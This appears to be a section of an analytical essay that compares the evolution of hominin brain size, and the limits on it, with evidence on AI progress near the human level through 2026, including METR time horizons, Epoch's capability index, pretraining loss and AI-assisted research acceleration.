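The timing of brain growth might help identify its cause. Gingerich divides the record into four phases. Brain size changed little between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until near the end of the Pleistocene. But when the record is divided into periods of 50,000 years instead of 100,000, the two phases of growth can't be distinguished from random change.

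Püschel and colleagues disagree that brain size went through long pauses in its growth. They found that it grew within species, and that this growth accelerated over time and was fastest in Neanderthals. Miller and colleagues also found that the increase in brain size relative to body size accelerated. Püschel's group thinks this acceleration fits a feedback loop in which larger brains supported richer social life, culture, technology or language, which made still larger brains worthwhile.

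Diet may also have limited brain growth. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) compared pairs of primate species and found that body size tends to change first after two lineages split. The brain takes about two to nine million years to catch up, and in monkeys and apes it often keeps growing beyond the size expected for the body. Species with larger brains for their bodies tended to live in larger groups and eat more fruit, which provides more accessible energy than leaves. Dunbar concludes that predation favoured larger groups, that larger groups required larger brains, and that these brains required a richer diet.

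Part of the evidence for the lag is weaker than it looks. Dunbar sorted the pairs into clusters by how far they fell from a trend line, then found very strong trends within the clusters. Sorting points this way tends to produce strong trends whether or not the groups are real. Without the clusters, time since the split accounts for only about 20 per cent of the variation.

Dunbar dates a steep rise in hominins' relative brain size to about 2.5 million years ago, a shift to eating more meat to about 2.0 million and the start of active hunting to about 0.6 million. The last two dates roughly match the starts of Gingerich's two phases of brain growth. That suggests food mattered, but the matches could be a coincidence, and Gingerich finds no simple explanation for the phases in the records of climate, other animals or hominin behaviour. Researchers also disagree about the role of body size.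 *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* links the earlier growth closely to changes in body weight, whereas Dunbar thinks the brain of *Homo* grew without a matching increase in body size.

Not every hominin followed the trend toward larger brains. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa roughly 335,000 to 241,000 years ago, with a brain of 465 to 610 ml in a body about as heavy as a chimpanzee's. Cofran and colleagues reconstructed the inside of its most complete skull and found that the overall shape was closest to that of Indonesian *Homo erectus*, whose brains were 30 to 80 per cent larger. The lower side of the frontal lobe, which in living people is active in speech and toolmaking, was relatively large, and its folds were arranged much like ours.

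If these features reflect better circuits, *Homo naledi* had them without the brain growth that Yudkowsky's Jevons argument would lead us to expect. But Cofran and colleagues warn that the position of the eye sockets could have widened the front of the skull, and that some of its shape may come with small size. Nobody knows what the circuits were like. The teeth developed slowly, as ours do, so a slow childhood may not always result from having a large brain. Slow growth could also have helped *Homo naledi* get by on less food. Gingerich left *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* out of the analysis because they belong to other branches, so the trend describes only the broad lineage that ended with a large brain.

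Neanderthals offer more support for the view that large brains are easy to evolve. Their brains were about as large as ours, and much of the growth took place within their own species, so the last part of the increase seems unlikely to have depended on a mutation found only in *Homo sapiens*. But the two species were close relatives and faced similar conditions, so they are far from independent tests of this view. Their brains also differed in proportion, with a cerebellum that appears to be larger in living people.

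Human brains may have shrunk since the Pleistocene. Tattersall accepts a fall of about 11 per cent, or 1.2 standard deviations. If that fall took 12,000 years, brains shrank about 30 times as fast as they had grown on average. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that people had come to rely more on knowledge held by their group. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline.

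Smaller bodies might explain some of the difference. Dunbar notes that living people are much smaller than fossil *Homo sapiens*, and finds that living people have larger brains relative to their bodies. But Püschel's group found almost no relation between brain and body size within hominin species, so people with smaller bodies would not necessarily have smaller brains. Even if brains did shrink, that would not show that extra brain tissue had stopped adding intelligence.

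### Cost, algorithms or falling returns

The best-supported explanation is that brain tissue burdens the body, which researchers have measured directly in growing children and in guppies. This burden can also explain why brains stop at a particular size. If the benefit and burden of brain tissue both rose in a straight line with brain size, selection would either shrink the brain to nothing or enlarge it forever. For growth to stop in between, the benefit must level off or the burden must rise more steeply. The burden seems to rise more steeply, because there are only so many hours in a day for feeding and a longer childhood multiplies the risk of death. Brains could therefore have stopped growing even if each addition still brought as much intelligence as the last.

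Energy demand is a poorer explanation for elephants, which could feed a human-sized brain more easily than people can. Their sparsely packed cortical neurons suggest that brain design limited them instead, which supports Yudkowsky's view, at least for differences between distant groups of mammals.

The evidence that scarce algorithms held back brain growth in the human line is mostly circumstantial. SRGAP2C, the gene that alters synapses, arose at about the time brains began to grow. Dunbar attributes the slow evolutionary response of primate brains to the energy they need and the difficulty of rewiring them. This makes it plausible that growth sometimes had to wait for changes in circuits, but no fossil shows that a brain stayed small because it lacked those changes.

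The fossil record is least informative about whether additional brain tissue brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. If brain size increased at an accelerating rate, the *reproductive* benefit of a larger brain was probably not collapsing, but the intelligence gained from extra tissue could still have been declining moderately. The genetic evidence is also compatible with a moderate decline.

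### Physical limits on brains and computers

Hofman argues that human brains are close to a physical limit. White matter, which contains the brain's long-distance connections, takes up a growing share of the brain as it gets larger. In monkeys, apes and humans, doubling the brain's volume doubles the grey matter but multiplies the white matter by about 2.4. White matter makes up about a third of a human brain, and Hofman projects that it would make up about half of a 3,000 ml brain. Signals would also have to travel further in a larger brain, and thicker fibres that carry them faster would take up still more room.

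In Hofman's model, the space left for everything outside the cortex reaches a maximum in a brain of about 3,500 ml. Beyond that size, the cortex and its wiring leave less room for the other parts, and at about 8,750 ml they would fill the whole brain. Hofman takes 3,500 ml as the point where processing capacity peaks. That is a large inference, because the model describes the volume of the brain's parts, not how well they compute. It also assumes that the primate trend continues far beyond the largest primate brain ever measured.

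Hofman also cites a 1995 model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, who estimated that a human brain processes 20 to 30 per cent less information than the best possible brain of its type, which would be about twice as large. Doubling the brain would then increase its processing by only 25 to 43 per cent. This is some of the clearest evidence for falling returns, though it too comes from a model. Both models leave room for growth, since 3,500 ml is about 2.6 times the average for living humans. Physical limits therefore probably didn't stop human brains from growing, although smaller gains from each addition could have been less likely to outweigh the biological drawbacks.

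All four of the limits that Hofman discusses have some counterpart in computers:

- **Wiring length.** The chips that train a large AI model have to exchange results constantly, and more chips need more cables and switches. But engineers have no skull to fit them into, and they can change the layout completely from one machine to the next.
- **Signal delay.** The fastest nerve fibres cross the human cortex in one to five thousandths of a second. Light in an optical fibre crosses a 100-metre building in half a millionth of a second. But a chip running at a billion steps a second goes through 500 steps in that time, whereas a neuron that fires seven times a second waits far longer between signals than the signals take to arrive. Relative to its own speed, the computer has the worse delay.
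- **Heat.** The brain gives off about 15 watts, which the blood carries away, while a single AI chip can give off hundreds. Cochrane's group thought heat would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size, but it already limits how closely engineers can pack chips.
- **Energy.** The same tenfold estimate applies to the brain's energy supply, provided that the body can find the food. A data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain, as long as its owner can pay for the electricity and the grid can deliver it.

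## What AI systems show about gains near the human level

AI systems now outperform the best people at some tasks, so we can compare forecasts about progress near the human level with what happened. If intelligence becomes much harder to raise at that level, progress should have slowed as systems approached it. Shulman and Cannell's reasoning suggests that more training would bring steady gains. Yudkowsky's suggests that better algorithms would matter most and might bring sudden jumps. If human ability comes mainly from culture, AI might learn quickly from what people have written down, then improve more slowly because it has nobody left to learn from. None of these predictions is precise enough for a conclusive test, but the record to December 2026 fits some better than others.

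### Whether progress slowed

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and the time they take sets each task's length. METR then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours. AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it can do.

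The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the best systems usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. Progress on these tasks therefore sped up as AI overtook those people.

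The exact horizons are uncertain. In METR's previous set of tasks, only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had human times that were measured rather than estimated. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time, which matters more here, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

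The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. The best systems had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the easy progress between two and 30 minutes doesn't explain the speed-up since then.

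Progress has also sped up on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, and Epoch dates the change to about April 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. That 20-point gain exceeds Epoch's estimates of the recent trend, which ranged from about 14 to 17 points a year.

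Points on this index, like IQ points, have no natural size. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, so none can show whether ability is growing exponentially or levelling off. Plateaus can also mislead. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, flattened near 93 per cent because some of its questions were faulty.

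Mathematics allows a more direct comparison with the best people. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, one point short of a gold medal. In July 2026 systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. That November OpenAI reported that one of its models had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

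In mathematics, AI went from performing just below the best school pupils to producing groundbreaking research in a little over two years. This is hard to reconcile with a steep rise in difficulty near the top of the human range, at least in that field.

### How much the inputs grew

Progress can be fast even when returns are poor, if developers are putting in far more computing power and research. Suppose ability rises by ten points a year while computing power doubles each year. If computing power then starts to grow tenfold a year and ability rises by 20 points a year, progress is twice as fast, but each doubling of computing power adds only about six points instead of ten.

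Epoch AI tries to separate these causes by comparing AI models' abilities with the computing power used to train them. If a new model matches an old one with a third of the computing power, its software is three times as efficient. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The same year Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent of 11 to 14 times as much computing power every year.

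The human brain is only three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Cannell put the total increase in computation at about tenfold. At the 2024 rates, AI developers make an increase that large in about a year. Yet hardly anyone would say that the AI systems of 2026 are as far above those of 2025 as people are above chimpanzees. No scale can measure both gaps, but the contrast suggests that a tenfold increase in training computation doesn't usually bring a gain as large as the one from chimpanzees to people. Something else, such as culture or changes in the brain's circuits, probably contributed much of that gain.

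Newer figures suggest that algorithms have contributed more to AI progress than outsiders thought. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. That is within the 10^24 to 10^26 range Cannell gave in 2023 for a human-level system. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid improvement in algorithms. This supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms, but the overall measures have risen fairly steadily, with no leap from a single new idea.

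### Small errors and large abilities

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They measure its error by the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and developers average these errors (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives the correct token a probability of 40 per cent has an error of −ln 0.4, or 0.92, on that token. Researchers call the average the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

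Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as training grows. A common form is

loss = E + k·C^(−α),

where C is computing power, k is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. E is the error that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is reducible. If α is 0.05, tripling the computing power multiplies the reducible error by 3^(−0.05), or 0.947, a cut of about 5 per cent. A tenfold increase cuts it by about 11 per cent, and halving it takes 2^20 times as much computing power, or roughly a million times.

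Returns therefore diminish very steeply when measured by prediction error, but a small fall in error can accompany a large gain in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives loss figures for the models of OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist. overfeed.news gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the later model that produced the groundbreaking mathematics. If α were 0.05 and all of the error were reducible, going from 0.91 to 0.76 with the same algorithms would take about 37 times as much computing power. It would take more if some of the error is irreducible.

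A fall of 0.15 in the loss raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 40 to 47 per cent. But probabilities multiply along a text, so over 100 tokens the newer model gives the correct passage a probability about three million times higher (e^15). This exaggerates the practical benefit, because a mathematician using the model doesn't need one exact passage. But the same multiplication applies to any task with many steps. A system that makes a fatal mistake on 2 per cent of steps completes a 100-step task 13 per cent of the time. Cutting the error rate to 1 per cent raises this to 37 per cent, and cutting it to 0.1 per cent raises it to 90 per cent.

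If mistakes were equally likely at every point in a task, halving their rate would double the time horizon. The same arithmetic applies to the chain of copied skills, and it might explain part of the growth in time horizons. METR's results only partly fit this explanation. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks of about that length, it solved a third on every attempt and another third on none. Many of its failures must have come from missing skills rather than chance mistakes.

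Ability can also rise when the loss hardly changes. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. Faisal gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

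| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses were almost the same. It also scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which was better at predicting text. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. A forecast based only on the scaling law for prediction would have missed these gains.

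In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and estimated that about half of their progress came from something other than better text prediction. Among models that predicted text equally well, the newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with a trend of 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models.

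Pretraining improved much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) notes that improvement on measures of ability sped up much less.

The graph makes the earlier return on pretraining look far too high, so its sudden change in slope may not mean that each fall in the loss now brings less ability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the gains in those years came from later stages of training. Dividing those gains by the tiny fall in the loss credits them to pretraining. The philosopher Toby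 Ord also suspects that the change in slope comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, because it used a small sample of its own code and newer models train more on code. Ivanov found that using code or ordinary web text made little difference for the downloadable models, which makes that explanation less likely.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, as it can with a proof or a program. A model can then try many approaches and learn from the ones that succeed, even if no person has written them down. When nobody can easily check the result, the model has to rely more on human examples and judgement. If AI progress does slow near the human level, we should expect it to slow on these hard-to-check tasks.

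AI is weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

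In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their argument is a good reason not to infer general superhuman ability from ability in mathematics. It doesn't show that open-ended ability has stopped improving, and METR finds that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too.

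Some forecasters estimate METR horizons from Epoch's index. By that method, the best AI in September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that this is 133 times the figure OpenAI gives for real work inside the company, which would be about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the two measures on the same models, the gap was 33-fold.

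The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and it looks too high even for METR's tasks, where the best models in November reached about that length with only 50 per cent success. The people METR timed were also new to each task, much like freelancers. If an employee who knows the code can do in 15 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, the same AI ability corresponds to a much shorter horizon when measured by the employee's time. These differences probably account for some of Naam's gap. But real work is also messier than a test, and METR has found that AI does worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result.

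This unevenness limits any comparison with human evolution. A person who can prove a deep theorem can also plan a week's work, but an AI system may be far better than humans at proving theorems and worse at planning. AI also learns from human writing, an advantage no hominin had, so its progress can't show how hard it would be to reach human ability without that knowledge.

Christiano expected AI's usefulness to rise fairly smoothly because developers select for it directly. Time horizons have grown fairly smoothly so far, with no jump like the one from chimpanzees to people. Individual abilities are less predictable. Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and groundbreaking mathematics appeared only once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. Overall progress can be smooth even if particular abilities arrive abruptly, because they don't all arrive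 at once.

### Whether gains lead to further gains

Shulman expected a fast takeoff mainly because AI systems would do AI research. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

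Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. The trend in the remaining data also depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Including unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely.

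The experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence that better AI speeds up research. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one task whose result was easy to measure, so the benefit may be smaller in most research.

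Whether a benefit of that size speeds up progress depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each new model makes researchers 1.8 times as fast as the last one did. If the next equal gain in ability takes 1.5 times as much research, it will arrive in 83 per cent of the time the last gain took, and progress will speed up. If it takes 2.5 times as much, it will take 39 per cent longer, and progress will slow down. The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence for the first case, but the company may also have been adding chips and staff, which would speed up progress even if AI's help alone were not enough.

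Work that AI can't speed up could also limit the effect. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. People still have to do some of the work, such as choosing research directions, and AI is weakest at tasks that need this kind of judgement. If such work takes up a fifth of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous would speed up the project only fivefold, or twofold if it takes up half.
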